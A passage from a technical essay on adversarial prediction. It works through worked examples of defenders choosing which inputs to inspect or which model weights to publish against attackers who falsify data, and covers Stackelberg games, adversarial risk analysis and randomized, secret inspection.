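and equal about 6.92 and 0.14. With no inspection, the worst attack lowers Wednesday's price by 0.68 and raises Thursday's by 0.74, which shifts Friday's forecast by 1.78 and Saturday's by 1.94.

| Action | Worst perturbation (Wednesday, Thursday) | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | −0.68, 0.74 | 6.92 |
| Inspect Wednesday | 0, 1 | 3.81 |
| Inspect Thursday | 1, 0 | 3.25 |

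Alfeld and colleagues give the losses for the two inspections and conclude that the forecaster should inspect Thursday. They do not give the loss for no inspection, so we calculated 6.92 from their matrix. Inspecting Thursday cuts the worst loss by 53%, and inspecting Wednesday by 45%.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this choice. If the forecaster counts Saturday's squared error double, inspecting Wednesday leaves a worst loss of 5.375 and inspecting Thursday leaves 5.5, so he should inspect Wednesday. He should also inspect Wednesday if the attacker can move Wednesday's price 10% further than Thursday's, because the worst loss is then 3.81 if he inspects Wednesday and 3.93, up from 3.25, if he inspects Thursday. The forecaster doesn't need to estimate c, but he needs a fairly good estimate of how far the attacker can move Wednesday's price relative to Thursday's.

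### How to encode an inspection

An inspection fixes one entry of α at zero, which flattens the ellipsoid by one dimension. Expressing this through C would require an infinite penalty on changes to that feature, and an ordinary matrix can't have infinite entries. But the formula for the worst attack uses only G⁻¹, in which an infinite penalty becomes a zero, so Alfeld and colleagues set the inspected feature's row and column of G⁻¹ to zero. When the forecaster inspects Wednesday, the only nonzero entry left in G⁻¹ is the 1 for Thursday, and K keeps only Thursday's column of M. The squared singular value of K is then 3.8125, as expected.

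This is exact when G is diagonal, so that the limit treats each feature separately. In all of their experiments the limit was a unit sphere, and the rule works. It can fail when the limit ties features together. Suppose false prices attract less suspicion when both move the same way, and the attacker's limit is

α_W² + α_T² − 1.2α_Wα_T ≤ 1

If the forecaster inspects Wednesday, α_W = 0 and the limit becomes α_T² ≤ 1, so the worst loss is still 3.81. If he inspects Thursday, it is still 3.25. The zeroing rule gives different answers, which depend on how he factors C. Many matrices G satisfy GᵀG = C, and Theorem 2 gives the same worst loss for all of them, but not after he zeroes a row and a column.

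| Method | Inspect Wednesday | Inspect Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| Zeroing, G upper triangular | 5.96 | 3.25 |
| Zeroing, G lower triangular | 3.81 | 5.08 |

An upper triangular matrix has only zeros below its diagonal, and a lower triangular one has only zeros above it. Software commonly produces one or the other, and with the lower triangular G, the forecaster would inspect the wrong day.

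To fix this, the defender deletes the inspected feature's row and column from C and its column from M before factoring C. The defender then finds a new G for the smaller C and applies Theorem 2 to the reduced problem.

This assumes that the limit applies to the data after the inspection. The attacker might instead be able to submit a false Wednesday price that she knows the forecaster will ignore, to make her Thursday price look more natural. Her feasible set is then a projection of the original ellipsoid instead of a slice through it, so the defender should keep the original G⁻¹ and set only the inspected column of M to zero. In the example, inspecting Wednesday would leave 5.96 and inspecting Thursday would leave 5.08.

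### Other models, losses and limits

A defender choosing between several models can use the same calculation, computing VMG⁻¹ for each and comparing the largest singular values. For example, if a forecaster predicts that Friday's and Saturday's prices will both equal Thursday's, his matrix has two identical rows (0, 1). His worst loss without an inspection is 2, compared with 6.92 for the original rule.

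The comparison must also include accuracy. If the ordinary forecast errors average zero and the attacker cannot foresee them, the expected squared error under attack is the ordinary squared error plus the loss from the attack. The simpler rule is then better against the worst attack if its ordinary squared error exceeds the original's by less than 4.92.

Forecasters often measure error by the sum of absolute deviations (the ℓ1 norm) or by the largest single deviation (the ℓ∞ norm). Alfeld and colleagues point out that the worst attack remains easy to compute if the attacker's limit has the same form as the loss. But they swap the formulas for the two norms, giving the largest row sum of absolute entries for ℓ1 and the largest column sum for ℓ∞. Hendrickx and Olshevsky list them correctly, with column sums for ℓ1 and row sums for ℓ∞.

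The price example confirms this only once the forecaster makes an inspection, because the largest row sum and the largest column sum of the full matrix are both 2.75. If he inspects Wednesday, raising Thursday's price by 1 shifts Friday by 1.5 and Saturday by 1.25. The total deviation is 2.75, which is the column sum, while the largest row sum is only 1.5. The printed rule for ℓ1 gives 1.5 for either inspection, so a forecaster who followed it would have no reason to prefer one. The correct figures are 2.75 for Wednesday and 2.5 for Thursday, so he should inspect Thursday.

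The limit and the loss can also have different forms. Alfeld and colleagues warn that such combinations are often intractable and give a quadratic loss with linear constraints as an example, but some problems of that form are easy. A separate cap on each feature, like the hacker's daily limit on false website visits, makes the feasible set a box, which is the hard case. A cap on the total of all changes, like the trader's limited stock, is easy. The corners of the feasible set are then the perturbations that put the entire allowed change into one feature, so the defender only has to check each column of M.

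According to Objois and Vladu, three families of combinations are known to be easy for every matrix: a limit on the total change with any standard loss, any standard limit with the largest single deviation as the loss, and a spherical limit with squared error. The table applies five combinations to the price example.

| Attacker's limit | Defender's loss | No inspection | Inspect Wednesday | Inspect Thursday |
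|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes add up to at most 1 | Sum of squares | 6.92 | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| Each change at most 1 | Sum of squares | 13.81 | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| Changes total at most 1 | Sum of squares | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| Changes total at most 1 | Sum of absolute deviations | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Each change at most 1 | Largest deviation | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Inspecting Thursday is at least as good as inspecting Wednesday in every row, but the benefit varies widely. When the attacker's total change is capped, inspecting Wednesday doesn't help, because her most damaging attack already doesn't change Wednesday.

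### Inspecting several features at once

Theorem 2 also covers a defender that can verify more than one feature. The calculation removes all the inspected columns and finds the largest singular value of the rest. This is difficult when there are many combinations to check. There are 10 ways to choose two days out of five, about 2.1 million ways to choose five features out of fifty, and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten out of a hundred.

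Choosing inspections one at a time, each time adding the one that helps most, can fail to find the best set. Suppose a utility forecasts electricity demand in a northern and a southern district. A unit change in either district's factory report shifts that district's forecast by 1, and a unit change in a shared weather reading shifts both forecasts by 0.6. The squares of the attacker's changes add up to at most 1.

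| Inspected | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.72 |
| Weather | 1.00 |
| One factory report | 1.48 |
| Weather and one factory report | 1.00 |
| Both factory reports | 0.72 |

The weather reading is the best single inspection because an attacker can use it to reinforce an attack through either factory report. If the utility already inspects the weather reading, also inspecting one factory report gains nothing, since the attacker can use the other. The best pair is the two factory reports. A utility that expects to make two inspections should therefore choose them together.

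Another shortcut is to compute the sum of squares of each column of VMG⁻¹ and inspect the features with the largest sums. If G is diagonal and the model has m outputs, the resulting worst loss is at most m times the best achievable. This is because, for any choice of inspected features, the worst loss is at most c² times the sum of the squared entries in the remaining columns, and at least c² times that sum divided by m, since the matrix has at most m nonzero singular values. The shortcut minimizes this sum. For the utility, which has two forecasts, the worst loss is therefore at most twice the optimum, and in this case the shortcut finds the best pair.

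The method is exact when the predictor has a single output (m = 1). Suppose an insurer uses a linear formula to quote one premium and knows how far an applicant can falsify each answer. The insurer should multiply each answer's weight by that distance and verify the answers with the largest results.

Power-grid operators face a related choice about which meters to protect. They estimate the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each substation, from meter readings that depend roughly linearly on that state. They usually have more readings than unknowns, so they can detect and reject inconsistent readings. An attacker can avoid detection by altering several readings to match a different state. Suppose three meters report the angle at substation A, the angle at substation B, and A minus B. If the attacker adds 1 to the first and third readings, all three are still consistent.

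Protecting the meters at A and B stops every consistent attack, because those two readings determine the third. Protecting only the difference would not, since the attacker could add 1 to both angles without changing it. In general, the protected readings must determine the whole state by themselves, which takes at least as many meters as unknowns. Choosing meters one at a time does work here. The operator goes through them in order of protection cost, cheapest first, and skips any whose reading the chosen meters already determine. This gives the cheapest set that provides full protection.

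The utility's problem is harder because it has no spare readings to compare and too few inspections to stop every attack. It would have to verify every input that affects a forecast to rule out every harmful attack, so it must limit the damage instead.

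## Models that assume something about the attacker's aims

A forecaster who prepares for the worst attacker ignores anything he knows about the real one, and in the price example this can make his loss much larger. Suppose the true prices are again 2 for Wednesday and 4 for Thursday, so the honest forecast is 4 for Friday and 2 for Saturday. The attacker wants a forecast of 5 and 3.5, which she would get by lowering Wednesday's price by one unit. Altering Wednesday's price takes no effort, but altering Thursday's by α_T takes an effort of 100α_T². Her loss is the squared distance between the forecast and her target, and her changes must still satisfy α_W² + α_T² ≤ 1.

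A forecaster who knew all this would inspect Wednesday. The attacker could then alter only Thursday's price, which she would raise by 0.03, and he would lose 0.004. A forecaster who knew only her limits would inspect Thursday, because that choice has the smaller worst-case loss. She would then lower Wednesday's price by one unit and hit her target exactly, and he would lose 3.25.

But the informed forecaster may be wrong about which attacker he faces. The table shows his losses against this attacker and two others. The 2017 paper does not include this example, but the figures follow from its matrix.

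| Attacker | Inspect Wednesday | Inspect Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Wants (5, 3.5), Thursday costly to alter | 0.004 | 3.25 |
| Wants (5, 3.5), both days free to alter | 2.99 | 3.25 |
| Wants (5.5, 3.25), both days free to alter | 3.81 | 3.25 |

If he is wrong only about her effort, he loses far more than he expected, but Wednesday is still the right day to inspect. If he is also wrong about her target, he can lose 3.81, which is more than he would have lost by assuming the worst. An error about the target alone would have to be very large to cause the same loss. If changing Thursday's price takes as much effort as he believes, she would move it by the full unit only if her target were about 27 times as far from the honest forecast as the target in the last row.

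If the defender inspects Wednesday, he loses at most 3.81, even if he misjudges the attacker's aims, because no perturbation within her limits does more harm. Trusting his information could reduce his loss by almost 3.25, but it could also increase it by 0.56. Any defender who knows the attacker's limits can calculate both numbers before committing.

### Choosing a model against known costs

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) gives the defender a wider choice. The defender picks the model's weights and publishes them, so the predictor is fixed before the attacker acts. The main example is a spam filter that scores each message, with high scores for spam. A single attacker represents all senders, honest and dishonest.

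The defender has not seen the future messages when it chooses the weights w, so both sides' costs are calculated on n past messages. The attacker changes each message's features from xᵢ to x̂ᵢ. If every message counts equally, the costs are

defender: average of ℓ_D(w·x̂ᵢ, yᵢ), plus (ρ_D/2)‖w‖²

attacker: average of ℓ_A(w·x̂ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The score w·x̂ᵢ is a weighted sum of the features, yᵢ is the message's true label, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second part of the attacker's cost is her effort, weighted by ρ. The defender's loss compares the prediction with the true label, so it also penalizes a predictor that was inaccurate to begin with. The 2017 model leaves out this penalty.

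The defender's bilevel problem is to choose w to minimize

the largest defender's cost over all altered data sets that minimize the attacker's cost, given w.

Such problems are NP-hard even when every function and constraint is linear. Brückner and Scheffer's theorem reduces their problem to a single level if the attacker's loss is smooth and convex in the score, her effort is the squared distance defined above, and she can reach any combination of feature values.

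The proof begins with one message. For fixed w, the attacker's cost is the sum of a convex loss and a strictly convex effort, so exactly one set of feature values minimizes it. At that minimum the slope is zero:

ℓ_A′(w·x̂)w + ρ(x̂ − x) = 0

Here ℓ_A′ is the rate at which her loss rises with the score. The equation shows that x̂ − x must be a multiple of w. This makes sense because any sideways movement would take effort without changing the score. Write the altered features as x̂ = x + τw. The score then changes by τ‖w‖², and the number τ satisfies

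τ = −ℓ_A′(w·x + τ‖w‖²)/ρ

The defender can now replace the attacker's optimization with one such equation per message, and choose w and the τ's together. If two messages have the same features, the attacker is indifferent between them, but they also get the same score, so the defender's loss is the same either way. The resulting problem is still not convex, so standard software can find a solution that is better than those nearby, but not necessarily the best one overall.

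The result is simplest when the attacker only wants low scores, so that ℓ_A equals the score and ℓ_A′ = 1. Then τ = −1/ρ, and every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ. The defender can compensate for this drop exactly. An ordinary support vector machine, a common type of classifier, is trained to keep the scores of both classes at least 1 away from the cutoff. Against this attacker, the defender should require a margin of 1 + ‖w‖²/ρ for spam and only 1 − ‖w‖²/ρ for legitimate mail. As the penalty ρ on the attacker's effort grows, both margins approach 1, as in the ordinary method.

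The theorem does not apply if the attacker's loss is instead the negative of the defender's, because the two losses can both be convex only if they are linear. Brückner and Scheffer show that the bilevel problem then becomes a minimax problem in which the attacker can move each message only a limited distance. This minimax problem is the counterpart of the worst-case inspection problem, with a defender who chooses weights.

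Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, point out that models of this kind assume the defender knows the attacker's utility function, an assumption called *common knowledge*. In their example, a wine company rates wines by formula and expects a rival to hack its measurements. To apply the method, the company must already know something about how costly each falsification is to the rival.

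The theorem also includes no restraint on the attacker except effort, so she may use feature values that no real message could have, such as a fractional word count. If the defender uses too high a value of ρ, the scores fall further than the margins allow for, and no feasible set limits the damage.

Brückner and Scheffer earlier studied a version in which both sides move at once. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither side gains by changing its move alone. They warn that this solution can fail badly if there are several equilibria, if the attacker does not play her equilibrium move, or if she can find out about the model in advance. The last condition holds for a published predictor, which rules this solution out.

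### The least-squares case

When both sides measure loss by squared error, the attacker's effect on a prediction has a simple formula. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, study an attacker with target z who minimizes

(w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²

where γ is the weight on her effort. As before, she moves along w, so x̂ = x + τw. If the honest prediction is p, she chooses τ to minimize (p + τ‖w‖² − z)² + γτ²‖w‖². The solution is τ = (z − p)/(γ + ‖w‖²), and the prediction moves from p to

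(γp + ‖w‖²z)/(γ + ‖w‖²)

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction p and the target z. A higher penalty on falsification keeps it closer to p. If the predictor's weights are larger, each unit of falsification moves the prediction further, so the average shifts toward z.

Suppose an insurer asks applicants only for their annual mileage, and a driver's true expected cost is $100 per thousand miles. With mileage in thousands and cost in hundreds of dollars, the accurate weight is 1. If every applicant wants a predicted cost of zero and γ = 4, a driver who covers 10,000 miles reports 8,000, and the insurer predicts $800 instead of $1,000.

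An insurer that knows z and γ can do better by setting the weight to 2. The driver now has more to gain from lying and reports 5,000 miles. With a weight of 2, this report gives exactly $1,000. The insurer predicts how much drivers will lie and corrects for it, though it doesn't stop them from lying. This works at every mileage because every driver reports half their true figure.

The table shows predictions for the same driver if the insurer has misjudged her.

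| The driver's actual behavior | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is half as costly as assumed (γ = 2) | $667 | $667 |
| Lying is as costly as assumed (γ = 4) | $800 | $1,000 |
| Lying is twice as costly as assumed (γ = 8) | $889 | $1,333 |
| She tells the truth | $1,000 | $2,000 |

With the larger weight, the insurer predicts twice an honest driver's true cost. It has replaced a moderate error on liars with a large one on honest drivers. Inspections don't carry this risk because they leave predictions for honest drivers unchanged.

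The least-squares game is also unusual because a computer can find the best weights overall, even with thousands of features. Wang and colleagues credit the first such method to Bishop and colleagues (2020), who narrowed in on the answer by solving a series of typically about 30 convex problems. Wang and colleagues replaced the series with one much smaller convex problem, which they solved up to 20,000 times faster in their tests.

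### When the attacker is indifferent

Ties were harmless in Brückner and Scheffer's theorem and the 2017 one because tied attacks produced the same prediction, but in other cases they can produce different ones. Suppose a driver whose honest quote is $1,000 wants any quote of $900 or less, and can reach anything down to $600 without effort. She is indifferent among quotes from $600 to $900, so the insurer can't tell which she will choose even if it knows her loss function exactly. Under the optimistic convention it expects her to choose $900, an error of $100, and under the pessimistic one it expects $600, an error of $400.

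Optimism can be reasonable if the defender can adjust its action slightly. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) adopts the optimistic convention for a game in which a defender divides its guards among several sites. The attacker's payoff at site i is rᵢ − cᵢpᵢ, where rᵢ is the reward, pᵢ the probability that guards are there, and cᵢ the amount by which full protection would reduce her payoff. If two sites have rewards of 6 and 4, and c = 10 for both, guarding them with probabilities of 60% and 40% makes both worth zero to her. If the defender would rather she attacked the second site, it can shift one percentage point of protection to the first. Her payoffs become −0.1 and 0.1, so she attacks the second site, as the optimistic convention assumes, and the defender loses very little by making the change.

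A forecaster who can only inspect one day or the other cannot make a small adjustment of this kind, so he has more reason to be pessimistic. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) applies the pessimistic convention to a defender who chooses the weights of a regression model. In one example, a surveyor values houses by formula, and an owner lies about the distance to the nearest station. The owner alters the house's features to bring the valuation as close as possible to a target price. The surveyor trains on some unaltered records and some that the simulated owner has altered, and assumes that among alterations equally good for the owner, the owner picks the one worst for the surveyor.

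Unlike Brückner and Scheffer, Benfield and colleagues don't require the attacker's problem to be convex or to have a unique solution. They also replace effort with a hard limit on how much the altered record may differ from the true one, since a surveyor would easily catch an owner who moved a house four kilometers in the record. The surveyor still has to know the owner's target.

In their linear model, however, the pessimism makes no difference. Many alterations may bring the valuation equally close to the target, but they all produce the same valuation, and the surveyor's loss depends only on that valuation. Ties would matter if the owner wanted any price above some threshold.

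The limit also allows some large changes, because Benfield and colleagues measure the difference between two records by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. Doubling every feature leaves the angle at zero, so the rule treats the doubled record as identical to the original. If the model has no constant term, and the honest valuation and the target are both positive, an owner can hit the target exactly by scaling all the features by the same factor. A defender who wants to prevent this has to limit the size of the changes as well.

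### Beliefs about the attacker

A defender may have some idea of the attacker's aims without being sure of them. Game theorists usually represent this uncertainty by giving each player a *type*, which determines her payoffs and is known only to her. John Harsanyi introduced this approach in the 1960s. In the standard form, both players start from the same probabilities over types, and each knows that the other does. The solution is a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, a plan for each type of each player such that no type would gain by changing only its own plan. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) applies games of this kind to regression.

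Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, object that this only moves the problem. Attackers conceal their aims, so a defender has little reason to think it shares a set of probabilities with them. Their alternative, *adversarial risk analysis*, treats the attacker's behavior as one more uncertain quantity in the defender's own decision. The defender proceeds as follows:

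1. It writes down a probability distribution over the attacker's aims and beliefs.
2. It draws an attacker at random from that distribution and calculates her best response to each defense action.
3. It repeats this many times, which gives the probability of each attack under each action.
4. It chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

The forecaster's table of three attackers shows how this differs from worst-case planning. Suppose he thinks he faces the first attacker with probability q and the third otherwise. If he inspects Thursday, he loses 3.25 against either one. If he inspects Wednesday, he loses 0.004 against the first and 3.81 against the third, so his expected loss is about 3.81(1 − q). This is less than 3.25 if q is above 15%, so he could have good reason to inspect Wednesday even if he thought the first attacker unlikely. If he thought the two attackers equally likely,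 he would expect to lose 1.91 by inspecting Wednesday.

Publishing the defense makes this method easier to use, because an attacker who has seen the inspection can calculate the defender's reply instead of guessing it. If neither side sees the other's choice before moving, the defender has to model what the attacker believes about her, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest following this chain until the defender has no more information to draw on, then assigning a neutral distribution.

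In adversarial risk analysis, the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims instead of specifying them exactly, so even vague knowledge helps. But wrong probabilities can lead to a worse defense. A forecaster who put q at 50% when only 5% of attackers were of this kind would lose about 3.62 on average, instead of 3.25. The mix of attackers may also depend on the defense. If the forecaster announces every week that he will inspect Wednesday's price, anyone who can easily alter Thursday's price has more reason to try, and q falls.

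All these models assume the attacker makes her best move, given her aims. *Quantal response* is a common alternative, in which she chooses better moves more often but sometimes makes worse ones. A parameter λ sets how reliable she is, from random choice at zero to perfect play as λ grows. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) applies this to a deception game on a network of eight nodes, using standard severity scores for software flaws. The defender's payoff was −48.94 against a perfect attacker. Against an unreliable attacker, it was −47.34 at λ = 0.1, −51.19 at λ = 0.5 and −49.88 at λ = 2.

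The defender thus did slightly worse against some error-prone attackers than against a perfect one. This can happen whenever the game is not zero-sum, because an attacker's mistake may hurt both sides, as when the first insurance applicant forges a credit history that the insurer has not verified. The minimax calculation already covers such mistakes, since it allows any perturbation within the attacker's limits, whatever the reason for it.

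### Learning which attacker one faces

A defender who meets many attackers may learn to tell them apart. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) study a leader who faces a series of followers, each of a type from a known list. Before each round, both players see some *context*, such as the season or a recent sighting of poachers in a wildlife park. The leader commits to a strategy, the follower replies, and the leader then learns the follower's type. The leader tries to keep its *regret* low, where regret is the total amount by which it falls short of what it would have earned by knowing each type in advance. Each time a forecaster faced the first attacker in the table and inspected Thursday, he would add about 3.25 to his regret.

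If an adversary chooses both the contexts and the types, and any relation between them is possible, the leader may keep making mistakes at a steady rate forever. Balcan and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed rule links context to type, and that the leader has a list of candidate rules that includes it. For example, if three types of poacher each come in a different one of three seasons, a leader who has seen which types come in two of the seasons can work out which will come in the third.

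A leader can learn to play well without first learning to predict the attacker's type, and Balcan and colleagues prove that predicting the type can be much harder. In some games the leader can learn to play optimally even though there is no limit on how many times it might guess the type wrong, because some wrong guesses are harmless. Inspecting Wednesday is best against both of the first two attackers in the price table, so the forecaster loses nothing by mistaking one for the other. Balcan and colleagues define a new measure of difficulty that counts a mistake only by how much the leader loses from it, and prove that this measure determines the lowest regret any method can guarantee.

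This guarantee holds only if every attacker is of a listed type and the leader knows how each type will respond to each of the leader's strategies. The leader must also have a list of rules that includes the true one, and learn the attacker's type after each round.

The last requirement, finding out the attacker's type, is hard for the defender of a fixed predictor to meet. The defender never sees the true input or its own loss, and the altered input generally does not reveal who altered it. An insurer could address this by investigating a sample of applications afterwards. It could then change which answers it verifies from month to month without retraining the model. Estimating the attacker's aims from the altered data alone is a harder statistical problem.

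### Committing once when costs are unknown

Some defenders choose a classifier once and cannot revise it after people respond. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that a small error in estimating people's costs can then make the classifier very inaccurate.

A lender scores applicants, all of whom want to be accepted. Half are bad risks with a true score of 0, and half are good risks with a true score of 0.1. The lender believes that applicants will find it worthwhile to inflate their scores by up to 1. Bad risks could then reach 1 and good risks 1.1, so a cutoff of 1.05 would separate them perfectly. If the actual limit is 1.1, the bad risks reach 1.1 and the lender accepts everyone. If it is 0.9, the good risks reach only 1 and the lender rejects everyone. In both cases, a 10% error in the lender's estimate reduces its accuracy from 100% to 50%, the same as random guessing.

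Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy, a minimax choice over a set of possible costs, falls between the models above and the 2017 one, since the defender knows something about effort but attaches no probabilities to it. How much it helps depends on the size of the set. If the lender can narrow the inflation to between 0.96 and 1.04, a cutoff of 1.05 is right for every possibility. If it can only narrow it to between 0.9 and 1.1, no single cutoff is right for every possibility, because the cutoff would have to be above 1.1 to keep out the bad risks but no higher than 1 to admit the good ones. A cutoff that is right for every possibility exists only if the lender knows the inflation to within a range narrower than the gap between the two groups.

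Uncertainty about γ matters less when the prediction is a number. In the mileage example, suppose the insurer knows only that γ is at least 2, and that some drivers may be honest. A weight of about 1.3 has the smallest worst-case error. The prediction for a driver who covers 10,000 miles is then $705 if γ = 2, $914 if γ = 4, $1,073 if γ = 8 and $1,300 if she tells the truth. The insurer is never wrong by more than about 30%. The accurate weight of 1, which ignores lying, could be wrong by 33%, so the calculation gains this insurer very little. It is mainly useful for avoiding a weight of 2, which could be wrong by 100%.

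### The charge of pessimism

Brückner and Scheffer objected in 2011 that minimax play often rests on "overly pessimistic" assumptions. A fraudster who profits from stolen account details wants her messages to get through. She gains nothing when a filter blocks honest mail, even though that also hurts the filter's owner. A defender who assumes she wants to do as much harm as possible is therefore preparing for an attacker with different aims. In Brückner and Scheffer's spam tests, filters designed for a sender with her own aims beat the worst-case filter more often than they lost to it. Benfield and colleagues likewise found that their regression models became less accurate when they gave the simulated attacker control of too many training records.

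The first theorem in the 2017 paper by Alfeld and colleagues supports a reply. If a defender knows only the attacker's limits, the minimax value is exactly what it could lose to the worst attacker it cannot rule out. That value is too pessimistic only if the defender can rule out this attacker, which takes information that the defender does not have in the model.

Pessimism also does different harm in the two settings. When a defender chooses weights, preparing for an attacker stronger than the real one changes the predictions for everybody, including honest people. The tests on spam and regression measured this harm. Choosing an inspection doesn't change the model, so honest inputs get the same predictions as before, and excessive caution can at worst send the inspector to the wrong day. That can still cause a large loss, such as the forecaster's loss of 3.25.

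How confident a defender must be in its information before acting on it varies greatly from case to case. The forecaster should act on his if he thinks it has at least a 15% chance of being right. Suppose the mileage insurer thinks that drivers either lie exactly as it predicts or tell the truth, and wants the smallest average error. It should choose a weight of 2 over a weight of 1 only if it is at least 83% sure that they lie. The thresholds differ because the forecaster stands to save 3.25 and risks 0.56, while the insurer stands to save $200 on each driver who covers 10,000 miles and risks $1,000.

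## Secrecy in theory: what can be published and what must stay hidden

In the price example, the attacker knows which day the forecaster will inspect. He inspects Thursday, so she alters Wednesday's price, and he loses 3.25. If she had to guess the day, she would sometimes guess wrong, and her false price would then have no effect. Alfeld and colleagues rule out such guessing by assuming no security through obscurity. The assumption comes from cryptography, where the defender can still keep one secret.

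### Kerckhoffs's principle

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second is that the system must not require secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. By "secrecy" he meant hiding the tables, code books and machines, as opposed to the key. An army has to issue this equipment to many officers, any of whom might lose it in battle. Kerckhoffs recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

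Petitcolas (2023), in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws a general rule from these two requirements. A system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace, because any secret is a possible point of failure. Claude Shannon later put the principle as "the enemy knows the system". Designers should assume that the enemy knows the system, but they don't have to publish it.

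Machine learning researchers cite Kerckhoffs to justify studying well-informed attackers. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) assumed that an attacker who poisons training data knows both the defender's algorithm and all the clean data. They argued that relying on secrecy is poor practice, and that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway.

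The defender in the 2017 model has no secrets, not even the equivalent of a cipher's key. The attacker sees the model, the inspection and the true input. The defense still works because, even with this knowledge, she can't gain by falsifying a verified answer. The defender could have something like a key by choosing the inspection at random each time and hiding the choice.

### The model, the true input and the defense

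Hiding the model from the attacker does not change the defender's guarantee, because the upper bound in Theorem 1 holds whether she calculates her perturbation or picks it blindly. Hiding the model can still reduce the actual loss. If the forecaster inspects nothing, an attacker who knows the model can cause a loss of 6.92, while one who changes the prices in a random direction causes an average loss of 3.53.

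Once the forecaster inspects Thursday, the attacker's ignorance of the model no longer helps him. Suppose she wants higher forecasts and raises Wednesday's price by one unit because she assumes this will raise them. Both forecasts fall instead. She ends up further from her goal, but the forecaster still loses 3.25.

The defender usually cannot hide the true input, since applicants, for example, know their own ages. For a linear predictor, the most harmful perturbation also does not depend on the true input. The true input matters more to an attacker who wants a specific prediction. If she wants Friday's forecast to be 5.5, she has to know whether the unperturbed forecast is 4 or 7 to know which way to push it.

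The defense action is different because the defender can publish its policy while hiding the outcome. An insurer might announce that it verifies age on 40% of forms and credit history on the rest, without telling an applicant which of her answers it will verify. The 2017 model considers only pure commitments, for which the policy and the outcome are the same.

A secret but fixed inspection is a poor substitute for a random one. If the forecasts are public, an attacker can alter Wednesday's price one week and Thursday's the next, and see which change affects the forecast. If the forecaster makes a new random choice of what to inspect each week, the attacker learns nothing from his past choices except the odds, which she already knows.

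### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

Suppose the forecaster inspects Thursday with probability q and Wednesday otherwise, and publishes q. The attacker chooses α_W and α_T before she learns which day he drew. If he inspects Thursday, only her change to Wednesday's price has an effect, and he loses 3.25α_W². If he inspects Wednesday, he loses 3.8125α_T². His expected loss is

3.25qα_W² + 3.8125(1 − q)α_T²

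Since α_W² + α_T² ≤ 1, the worst expected loss is the larger of 3.25q and 3.8125(1 − q). The forecaster minimizes it by making the two equal:

q = 3.8125/7.0625 ≈ 0.54

Both are then about 1.75, so inspecting Thursday 54% of the time and hiding the draw reduces his worst expected loss from 3.25 to about 1.75. Alfeld and colleagues don't work out this case, but the figures follow from their matrix.

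If the attacker sees the draw before she acts, she alters the other day's price. The forecaster's expected loss is then 0.54 × 3.25 + 0.46 × 3.81, or about 3.51, which is worse than if he always inspected Thursday. He should therefore make the draw only after both prices have arrived. If he visibly inspected Wednesday's price on Wednesday, she could save her whole effort for Thursday.

The benefit also depends on a limit shared across both days, so that changing one day's price leaves her less room to change the other's. If she can change each price by up to one unit independently, she will change both fully, and one of the changes will always get through.

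| Attacker's limit | Draw | Always inspect Thursday | Inspect Thursday 54% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared between the days | Hidden | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Shared between the days | Seen | 3.25 | 3.51 |
| Separate for each day | Hidden | 3.25 | 3.51 |

The insurer's choice works the same way. A false age lowers its prediction by $200 and a false credit history by $300. If applicants falsify at most one answer, verifying age 40% of the time and credit history the other 60% reduces the worst expected loss to $120, from $200 under the best pure commitment, which is to always verify credit history. If they can falsify both, the mixed policy loses $240 on average and the pure one still loses $200, so the insurer should always verify credit history.

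Two inputs are also a favorable case for the defender. Suppose a model has n inputs, each affecting a separate forecast equally, and the squares of the attacker's changes add up to at most 1. Inspecting one input at random reduces the worst expected loss by a fraction 1/n, which is half for two inputs but only 2% for fifty. Hiding which of fifty inputs will be inspected therefore protects much less than hiding a cipher key, because the attacker only has to avoid one input, whereas someone breaking a cipher has to find the one right key among a huge number.

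The figure of 1.75 is also an average. If the attacker changes only Thursday's price, the forecaster loses nothing 54% of the time and 3.81 the rest of the time. A forecaster who cannot survive a single loss above 3.5 should always inspect Thursday.

Theorem 1 covers pure commitments, and only its first half extends to random ones without further proof. Every attacker must pick a perturbation within her limits before the draw, so the forecaster's expected loss is at most 1.75 whatever her aims. The second half relies on an attacker whose target is the worst prediction she can reach. When the inspection is random, the same perturbation can lead to two different predictions, and she can't have both as her target.

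An attacker for whom every perturbation except the most harmful one takes prohibitive effort would fill this gap, but a more ordinary attacker is enough in the price example. She wants (5.5, 3.25) when the honest forecast is (4, 2), measures her loss by squared distance, and perturbs without effort. Her best response uses her full limit, and with these odds, any perturbation that does so makes the forecaster lose 1.75 on average.

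### Why publishing the odds costs nothing

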